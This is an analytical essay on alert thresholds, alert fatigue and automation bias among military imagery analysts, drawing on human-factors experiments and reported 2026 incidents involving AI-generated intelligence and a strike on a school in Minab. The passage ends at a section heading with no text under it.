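At the low threshold, the software wrongly flags only one percent of empty tiles, but more than 99 percent of its alerts are false because there are ten thousand empty tiles for every target. Axelsson described this problem in network defence two decades ago as the base-rate fallacy, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still describes it as a primary cause of alert fatigue. It can mislead a buyer who tests a model on a set in which half the tiles contain targets, because 99 percent of the low-threshold alerts in that test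 would be correct.

Moving from the high to the low threshold finds 15 more targets and adds 76 hours of work, an average of about five hours per target. But the time needed to find each extra target rises steeply as the threshold falls. Just below the high threshold, finding one more target means clearing about 107 false alerts, which takes 53 minutes. At the low threshold, it means clearing about 2,600, which takes more than 21 hours. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how many hours of analysts' time one more target is worth. Spending 21 hours may be justified to find a mobile missile launcher but probably not to find an ordinary truck.

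The team could also require at least half the alerts to be correct. With this model, that would mean setting the threshold so high that the software missed 46 of the 100 targets.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

These figures assume that the analyst treats every alert with the same care and recognises every real target, but people adjust to the warnings they get. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting on an alert, from *reliance on silence*, which means taking no action or precaution as long as no alert comes. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that the two might be separate.

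False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because an analyst who keeps opening alerts and finding haystacks learns that alerts are usually wrong. Misses should mainly reduce her reliance on silence, but only if she finds out about them. In the tile example, a tile without an alert contains no target 99.9995 percent of the time at the low threshold and 99.998 percent at the high one. Nobody could notice that difference from experience, although the system misses four times as many targets at the high threshold. At either setting, she will learn from her daily work to doubt alerts and trust silence.

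The two responses are not always separate. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues (2007) in which people did a tracking task while an aid monitored something else. An aid that missed events made people rely less on its silence, as the theory predicts. An aid that raised false alarms reduced both responses, and people using it also tracked worse than people with no aid. One suggested explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses.

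That experiment seems to support high thresholds, but a study of student pilots from the same year supports lower ones. In Schuler's account, Wickens and Colcombe gave the pilots an imperfect aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better on both the warnings and their other task when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. So a moderate surplus of false alarms can be worth having. But the tile example has about 2,000 false alarms per miss at the low threshold and 44 at the high one, both far more than these pilots experienced.

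### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people tend to respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied it in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while about six containers a minute passed a control station. A system showed a green light or a red alarm for each container.

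The alarm always had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 percent across groups. Participants lost two points for either letting a bad container through or pulling out a good one.

In one experiment, participants could not inspect the containers. The group whose alarms were correct 10 percent of the time acted on only about 16 percent of them by the end, while the groups with 70 or 90 percent correct alarms acted on nearly all. Of the 35 participants in groups where at most half the alarms were correct, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of their alarms.

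Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable way to score points, because when most alarms are false and nobody can tell which, ignoring them all produces the most correct decisions. Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and not others, which does worse. If 30 percent of alarms are true, someone who acts on a random 30 percent of them will be right 58 percent of the time, against 70 percent for someone who ignores them all. But ignoring every alarm only makes sense if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is rarely the case when the alarms are for missile launchers.

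In another experiment, participants could check the raw data by opening an image of the container. The image always showed the correct answer, but checking it took about eight seconds away from their arithmetic task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of the alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the correct decision on 98 percent. When 70 percent of the alarms were correct, participants made the correct decision on only 82 percent, because they more often acted without checking.

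Giving participants an additional task made more difference than lengthening the check to about 14 seconds, which had little effect. With the extra task, participants whose alarms were correct 10 percent of the time ignored most of them, and three of the twelve in that group ignored more than nine in ten. They also checked less often when there was no alarm.

This is a good argument for linking each alert to the raw data and leaving analysts enough time to use it. The experiments don't show that an analyst will keep checking when 92 or 99 percent of her alerts are false, since at least 10 percent of alarms were correct in every group. The participants also worked for only about half an hour, and the check gave them a definite answer. A blurred tile often won't give an analyst one, and it may mislead her into accepting a wrong alert.

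Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies also found that people followed alarms without checking more often when more of the alarms were correct, and relied more on silences when more of the silences were correct. They switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when about 70 percent of alarms were correct. Only three of the studies recorded how often people checked alarms, so this figure could easily change with more data.

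### When almost every tile is empty

An analyst who opens every alert can still miss the target. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, people looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Researchers call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

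Some of these misses may be slips by people who have grown used to answering "no". In one laboratory task, people caught such slips when they could correct their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their last answer did not remove the effect.

People also miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare, even if other targets are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An analyst who sees trucks every day may therefore still overlook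 a missile launcher that appears once a year. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people searching continuously, a task closer to watching video, also missed the rarer of two targets more often and took longer to find it.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people typically make fewer hits and fewer false alarms when targets are rare. They seem to demand more evidence before saying "yes" and to stop searching empty images sooner. In signal detection terms, the analyst has her own threshold and raises it when targets are rare. If the team lowers the software's threshold, a smaller share of her alerts contains a target, so she may raise hers and cancel part of the gain in detections.

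In the tile example, this could cancel the whole gain. At the low threshold, slightly under 1 percent of her alerts are real. If she missed 30 percent of those, as Wolfe's participants did at 1 percent, she would report about 67 of the 95 targets. At the high threshold, 8 percent are real, and she would report more than 67 of the 80 targets if she missed fewer than about 17 percent. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because a box on the tile shows her where to look and Wolfe's participants had no such help. But a team that lowers its threshold should count both the targets the software flags and the targets its analysts report.

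The effect is hard to train away. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

### Is an aid below 70 percent worse than none?

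Designers who want a minimum standard for an aid often cite Wickens and Dixon (2007). According to Schuler, they used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare how well people did with an imperfect aid and without one. People did better with the aid when its reliability was above about 70 percent, and worse when it was below that. Although people are free to ignore a bad aid, they often keep following it to some extent.

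The figure is an average over very different tasks, and reliability explained only 41 percent of the variation in the results. The point at which an aid starts to do harm presumably depends on how well people do the task without it, so an aid that is right 65 percent of the time might help a novice but hinder an expert. The comparison with unaided people does not apply to feeds that nobody would otherwise watch.

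Applying the 70 percent figure to a filter raises a bigger problem. If *reliability* means the share of all judgments that are correct, including judgments that a tile is empty, it is almost uninformative when targets are rare. In the tile example, the low threshold is 99.0 percent reliable and the high one 99.9 percent. Software that never raised an alert would be 99.99 percent reliable. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft, whose accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. A filter's developers should therefore report its hit rate and positive predictive value separately, at the base rate the analysts will face.

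### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

Network defenders face the same trade-off. They use the term *alert fatigue* for what happens when alerts exceed what analysts can handle. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* proposes measuring it by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false-positive rate, and the decline in decision quality. A centre has alert fatigue when any of these exceeds a limit it sets for itself.

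This definition combines two problems that need different solutions. Analysts may leave alerts unopened because they lack time, in which case more staff would help. Or they may have learned that the alerts are worthless, which extra staff would soon learn too.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures that suggest both problems are common. According to a 2023 report by the vendor Vectra AI, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 percent of them, and consider 83 percent false. Vectra sells products for this problem, which is some reason to doubt the numbers. They also imply that an average team receives about 760 genuine alerts a day, which is hard to believe if "genuine" means a real attack. Studies in hospitals have found that between 85 and 99.4 percent of alarms are invalid.

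Conklin and colleagues describe how this looks to a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network. A hidden intrusion tool appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. Some alerts result from how the manufacturer installed the system, and nobody on board can clear them. The sailor learns which types are nearly always harmless and closes them unread. Analysts in security centres do the same, and Conklin and colleagues regard this as rational. It is a more selective version of the cry-wolf effect, because people ignore some kinds of alert but still respond to others.

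Teams can also write this habit into the software by adding an exception to a detection rule. If one depot keeps setting off false truck alerts, someone may exclude it. Each exception acts like a very high threshold for one place or one kind of event. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rule sets for detecting network attacks, reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist. An expiry date on each exception would force somebody to reconsider it.

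### Grading and ranking the alerts

A system can also tell the analyst how likely each alert is to be correct. In the tile example, it could show a red alert above the high threshold and a yellow one between the two thresholds. About one in 12 red alerts and one in 600 yellow alerts would be real. The analyst could then spend more time on the red ones. But she would learn that yellow alerts are almost never real, and if she stopped opening them, the effect would be the same as using only the high threshold.

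The evidence for such *graded alerts* is mixed. Schuler describes a test by Sorkin and colleagues (1988) in which six students did a tracking task and monitored numbers with either a simple alarm or one with four levels. The four levels helped only when the tracking was difficult. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) tried a graded visual alarm in a radar simulation where people looked for enemy submarines. The alarm did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects, though it changed where they looked and how readily they said "yes". Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms improved decisions significantly where people had no other information to go on, so an analyst who can open the video will probably gain less.

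How the system expresses the likelihood also matters. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, which Schuler also recounts, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a patient was to be ill after a positive test. They succeeded in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given counts of patients. So "about 1 in 12 of these alerts is real" will probably help an analyst more than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But in Schuler's own experiments, people who received likelihood information adapted to an aid only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience.

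Ranking the alerts by score is a simpler measure that could greatly increase the number of targets found. Suppose the tile team chooses the low threshold but has only four analysts, who together work 32 hours a day. In that time they can open 3,840 of the roughly 10,100 alerts. If they open them in order of arrival, they will reach about 36 of the 95 real ones, fewer than half the number they would have found with the high threshold and one analyst. If they start with the highest scores, they will reach about 90. This calculation assumes the analysts recognise every target they open. The low-prevalence effect suggests they would miss more towards the end of the queue, where hardly any tiles contain a target.

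### Asking a second sensor

A team could keep the low threshold and show the analyst only the alerts that a different sensor confirms. Suppose a radar detects 90 percent of the targets in the tile example and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alerts. About 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. One analyst can check them all in an hour and a half. The team finds more targets than it would with the high threshold, from a fifth as many alerts.

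These figures are also invented, and they assume that the sensors make unrelated mistakes. A camera and a radar may well do so, but a metal decoy may fool both. Two models that analyse the same picture are more likely to share mistakes, because if one labels a shadow as a truck, the other may well do the same. Requiring both sensors to agree also discards the targets that only one can detect.

The best experimental support for confirming alerts with a second sensor is indirect. It comes from Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment, in which some participants could check their alarms. Their check was infallible, which no second sensor is. The participants also made the decision themselves, whereas automatic confirmation removes alerts before anyone sees them. Showing the radar result next to the image would be closer to what Manzey and colleagues tested, but would save less time.

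### A threshold that follows staffing

If one analyst works at night and four work by day, a fixed threshold will suit one shift badly. A team could calculate how many alerts each shift can handle and set that shift's threshold to produce about that many. Working down a ranked queue until the shift ends has much the same effect.

Conklin and colleagues propose a more ambitious version for submarines, in which the threshold depends on how busy the crew is. Their system would estimate the crew's workload from data the boat already records, such as its depth, how many other vessels it is tracking and how often it has changed course in the past hour. When the crew is busy, the system would hold back low-value alerts.

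But a crew may be busiest exactly when an intrusion would do the most damage, so Conklin and colleagues want a separate estimate of how exposed the network is to attack. This would lower the threshold again whenever outside connections are open. They also leave the rate of change on the display out of their workload estimate, partly because an attacker might manipulate it. An enemy could still keep a crew busy in other ways, such as by sending more ships.

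Nobody has yet shown that this proposal works. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that such data can predict when people will review alerts badly, as a hypothesis. Manzey's experiment with the additional task supports the idea that busy people ignore more alarms, but not the idea that a submarine's depth is a good measure of how busy they are. The proposal also requires the system to keep every alert it handles without a human, so that someone can inspect it later, and to send a sample of these alerts for human review.

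Changing the threshold also changes what a lack of alerts means. If the tile team uses the high threshold at night and a ranked queue with four analysts by day, it will miss about one target in five at night and one in ten by day. A patrol leader who hears in the morning that there were no alerts overnight needs to know which threshold was in use, so the log should record it.

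## Checking an alert

The analyst has to judge each alert that arrives, whatever the threshold. Suppose our truck has just triggered one. Her screen shows a ten-second clip, a box, the word "truck" and a score of 0.62. She could confirm the label in two seconds without checking it, and if most of the system's labels are right, she would usually be right too. She checks to catch the wrong labels, and she doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

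### Five steps

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step guards against a mistake that people have made in experiments or in the 2026 incidents described below.

1. Look at the raw data before the system's label. The analyst plays the clip with the box and the class name hidden, and types what she sees. "Pickup, something long in the back" is enough. If she has already read "vehicle with mounted weapon", she is more likely to take a long object for a gun barrel.
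2. Ask how old the data are. One alert can combine video from a minute ago with a database entry from 2015 that calls the house a weapons store. The conclusion is only as current as the oldest item it depends on.
3. Seek a source that the system did not use. This could be another sensor, a patrol that passed the house yesterday, or a colleague who watched the road last week. A second program that reads the same database will probably repeat its mistakes.
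4. Name a rival explanation, and look for something that would tell the two apart. The long object on the pickup could be a gun or a load of drainpipes, and the video from before the alert may show which.
5. Record the judgment, including the first impression, the system's label, what she checked and what she concluded. The record should also show which parts of the report software wrote. Otherwise the next reader can't tell an alert that she investigated from one that she merely clicked.

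The first and last steps take seconds. The second is quick if the display shows the dates and very slow if it doesn't. The third and fourth can take minutes or days, so an analyst with 120 alerts in a shift has to reserve those two steps for alerts that could lead to something irreversible.

### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how often future officers follow wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had also attended university.

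Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They counted errors only in the easier half of the rounds, where the picture showed enough detail to tell whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile.

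Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

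Even these trials seem to include some in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If they did equally well later, and half of the advice was wrong, then wrong advice overturned a correct answer roughly one time in ten for cadets and one time in three for civilians. This crude estimate comes closer to what a supervisor needs to know, which is how often analysts abandon a correct answer because the system gave them wrong advice.

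The civilians' 52 percent is close to chance, since the question had only two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of what the experiment counts as automation bias may have been a sensible response to a task they could not do. But the groups still differed after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation.

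Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But the experiment measured whether people take advice from an AI, and chatbots became common in those three years, which could have made people more or less willing to take it. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

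The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of 516 trials and civilians in 45 percent of 1,592, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but these totals almost exactly match the numbers of all the easier trials with AI advice. If half of that advice was right, civilians had about 800 opportunities to reject correct advice, and the paper counts 718 rejections. Many of these were probably trials in which the first answer was already correct and there was nothing to change. People may well reject a lot of good advice, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

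### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a survey experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to test whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top.

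Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and the best informed know when to question it. The figures fit that account, but they include every change of answer, even changes from wrong to right. People at the top of the index may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may just have been more stubborn. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the sample also included few real experts.

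### Tumour cells and a countdown

Neither of these experiments involved professionals doing their own job. Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, regularly estimate by eye what share of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The estimate matters most around 25 percent, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology staff, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to judge 20 images without AI and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

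With the AI, the typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But the AI did slightly more harm than good at the 25 percent line, which decides whether the sample is suitable for the test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7 percent, a person who had been on the correct side of the line followed the AI to the wrong side. The opposite happened 29 times.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, because two estimates made by the same person two weeks apart often differ. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how many. Still, 7 percent is within the 6 to 11 percent range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier studies in other branches of medicine.

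People could usually make this mistake without fully adopting the AI's figure. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimates as a weighted average, the participant's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. A pathologist who first said 15 percent and then saw 45 percent would therefore end up near 30 percent, on the other side of the cutoff. Psychologists call this pull towards a figure one has just seen *anchoring*. An imagery analyst may do something similar with a label. She doubts that the long object is a gun but writes "possible weapon" as a compromise, and the commander who reads it has no reason to consider that the object might be a drainpipe.

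Participants made half of their estimates during a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. But people gave the AI's figure more weight when time was short, and their harmful changes left them further from the truth, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few harmful changes, that last difference could be due to chance. A countdown also isn't much like a real backlog, where spending longer on one case leaves less time for the next.

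Participants with more experience relied on the AI less, but an earlier experiment suggests that experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast images alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

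That looks like a far larger effect than in the other experiments, but the results are hard to compare because each uses a different total:

| Participants | Followed wrong advice | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| West Point cadets | 8.3% (adjusted) | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Young civilians | 9.0% | Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
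| Young civilians | 18.2% (adjusted) | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Pathology staff | 7% | All estimates made with the AI |

Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the images with wrong suggestions, where most of the harm occurs. Their radiologists also chose among several neighbouring categories, which are easier to confuse than a friendly and a hostile aircraft. The radiologists saw the suggestion from the start, whereas the cadets, civilians and pathology staff first made their own judgment. An analyst working through a queue of labeled alerts also sees the AI's suggestion from the start.

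### When a check is worth the time

An analyst who doesn't check an alert isn't necessarily careless. Suppose that *p* is the share of such alerts that are wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong alert and *C* is the cost of the check. Then checking pays if

*p × q × L > C*

If one alert in ten is wrong, and ten minutes of checking would expose 80 percent of the wrong ones, a check is worthwhile whenever acting on a wrong alert would be worse than losing 125 minutes of somebody's time. Sending a second drone to look at a haystack may not be that bad, but firing a missile at a farmer is far worse.

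If the developers improve the model until only one label in a hundred is wrong, the same check saves time on average only when an error would waste more than about 21 hours, so it makes sense to check fewer alerts. This may help explain a finding by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. But analysts who get used to skipping checks on hundreds of harmless alerts may also skip the check on an alert that leads to a strike.

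The calculation also leaves out the fact that the analyst spends the ten minutes herself, while the loss falls mostly on other people. She will therefore tend to check less than she should, even if she understands the odds perfectly.

### Explanations that save her the search

Developers often propose to reduce over-reliance by having the system explain its output. In the calculation above, an explanation can help only by lowering *C* or raising *q*, which means making it easier to check an alert well.

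The label "vehicle with mounted weapon" could come with either of two explanations. One is a sentence that cites a long, thin object at the rear of the vehicle. The analyst still has to wind back ten minutes to find out what the object is, so the sentence saves her no time, and it might do harm by making the label look better supported. The other is a link to the moment when the object first appears on the pickup. She clicks it and, within 20 seconds, sees two men with drainpipes. Even if only one label in ten is wrong, a check that short saves time on average whenever a wrong alert would waste more than about four minutes.

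*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) supports this account with an experiment in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, an explanation of the AI's solution made people less likely to accept a wrong one, since checking a given route is much quicker than finding one. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could solve the maze themselves. People were more likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation was hard to follow.

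Many judgments about images are harder to check than mazes. The pathology staff in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also had explanations. Their display marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed example images to illustrate its reasoning. The marks showed how the AI had reached its percentage estimate, but to verify it, the staff would have had to count the cells. Pathologists avoid counting in routine work because it takes too long, and nobody could have done it before a ten-second countdown ran out.

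Hood's participants at the NGA misjudged how explanations affected their reliance on advice. This is another reason to measure what analysts do with an explanation instead of asking whether they like it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that prompt people to verify the output independently. Romeo and Conti also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demand a lot of effort.

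An explanation of the model's reasoning also won't expose errors caused by outdated data. If the system correctly describes a building from an image taken in 2013, the explanation will be accurate, but the building may have become something else since then.

### Scores and "extensively tested" labels

Analysts can use confidence scores to decide which alerts to doubt first, if somebody has compared the scores with what turned out to be true. Participants in the two aircraft experiments did not see a score for each picture. In both experiments, some participants read that the algorithm or analyst advising them had gone through extensive testing and training for the task, and others read that testing was still under way.

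The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. For the civilians matched to them, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice those in its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact levels. Among all 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that the well-tested label raised switching by less than two percentage points.

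Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the label. Cadets who gave more weight to the "extensively tested" source therefore gained nothing by it. In a real watch, a false label will mislead the people who take such labels seriously, so somebody has to verify the testing behind the label, ideally on the terrain where the unit is working.

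AI output can also raise analysts' confidence in their own judgment. The pathology staff's average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the AI. When they felt surer of an estimate made with the AI, they had also moved closer to the AI's figure. An analyst may therefore feel certain after reading the label without having checked anything.

### Judging before seeing the advice

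Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is the best supported of the remedies considered here. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary explanations with designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one of these designs, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and participants disliked the ones that worked best.

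The aircraft experiments used the same safeguard, since every participant answered before seeing the advice. The cadets' error rate of 8.3 percent with wrong advice was therefore measured with the safeguard in place. An organisation whose analysts see the label first should expect a higher rate.

Judging first takes extra time and might make people cling to their first answer. Kahn and colleagues note that participants who kept a wrong answer may have distrusted the algorithm or simply been confident in themselves. A team that used this method for every alert could make fewer commission errors but reject more real alerts.

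The analyst's judgment also cannot be completely independent. Even if the display hides the box and the word "truck", she knows the clip is on her screen because the software found something. A reasonable compromise would be to hide the label for every alert that could lead to a strike, and for a random tenth of the rest. At half a minute each, a random sample of 12 alerts would take six minutes of a shift and give the supervisor a record of how often analysts change their minds once they see the label.

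### Accountable for what?

Checking an alert takes effort from the analyst, while an error harms other people, so it seems natural to hold her accountable, and this can work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Making them accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced the errors associated with automation bias.

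How carefully analysts check alerts depends partly on what they are held accountable for. If a supervisor counts how many alerts an analyst closes in an hour, the analyst has a reason to close them without investigating. An analyst held accountable only for bad outcomes may get that feedback once in a career, after people have been harmed. It seems better to review a sample of each analyst's recorded checks, including those on alerts that turned out to be correct. Reviewers should rate an analyst who investigated properly but reached the wrong conclusion above one who didn't investigate and happened to be right.

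Accountability can also lead analysts to defer to the system. An analyst who approves a wrong alert can blame the software, but if she overrules a correct one, the decision is visibly hers. Accountability was one reason Pierson's imagery analysts were cautious, but other analysts might respond to it by approving whatever the system shows them. To get honest checks, an organisation would have to treat the two errors alike when an analyst had equally good reasons for each.

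### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

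Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relates CNN's account of a mistake that began with a chatbot rather than a sensor alert. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that the identification had come from the chatbot.

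The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Officers who would have doubted a chatbot's answer received a document in a format they were used to trusting, and they could not tell from the format that no person had identified the cargo. If the analyst had recorded that a chatbot had identified it, as in the fifth step above, somebody might have asked a cargo specialist to read the manifest before any aircraft took off. A second report based on the same chatbot answer would only have made the claim look better confirmed.

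The story rests on four unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell whether a careful person might have misread the manifest the same way. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reported that neither Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, nor the Pentagon had issued a statement. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reported that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately respond.

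The problem also appears to extend beyond one analyst. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, with no common standard for verifying the output. In this case, a person caught the error in time, but the accounts give no reason for the closer look. If it was luck, the near miss is little evidence that someone would catch an error in the next report.

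### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon says it is still investigating.

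The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. Yet by around 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the military area. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures and a football field. In 2019, a US analyst noted changes at the site, but the note went into a different system from the one planners used for targeting.

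The accounts disagree about how old the planners' information was. Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that they relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the football field. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was over ten years old. That age fits the rest of the story better. Analysts had given priority to updating mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites such as this one.

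Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told reporters that over-reliance on AI contributed to the error. Some people at Central Command apparently expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, so by the officials' account they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Nobody has publicly established that Maven proposed the school as a target.

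CNN's sources gave a different account, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. They said the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some of the Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, but senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

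In the first account, people relied on software to catch stale data and it didn't, while in the second they overruled software that had caught it. Both could be true, because the warnings concerned records in the targeting databases, the misplaced expectations concerned Maven, and different people may have been involved. But the remedies differ. Staff who expect too much of Maven need to learn what it doesn't check. Commanders who override a correct warning already have the information, so a better explanation or a confidence score probably wouldn't stop them, but a rule against approving a strike on a flagged record without a recent image might.

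Such a rule would have taken time to follow when the government wanted more than 1,000 targets hit within a day. If finding and viewing a recent image took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would have required about 167 hours of work, which 21 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. A full review takes much longer, and one image won't always show who is inside a building. But in Minab, commercial images had shown the football field for about eight years.

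## Finding what the filter left out

A unit can know exactly how many false alarms its software raises and still have almost no idea how much the software misses. When an analyst opens a false alert, finds a haystack and closes it, the log records a mistake that somebody can count. But if the software discards a picture of a truck, nothing appears on her screen or in the log. She has no reason to open that picture before any other in the discard pile, and nobody learns of the miss unless the truck turns up some other way.

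### What a quiet screen can mean

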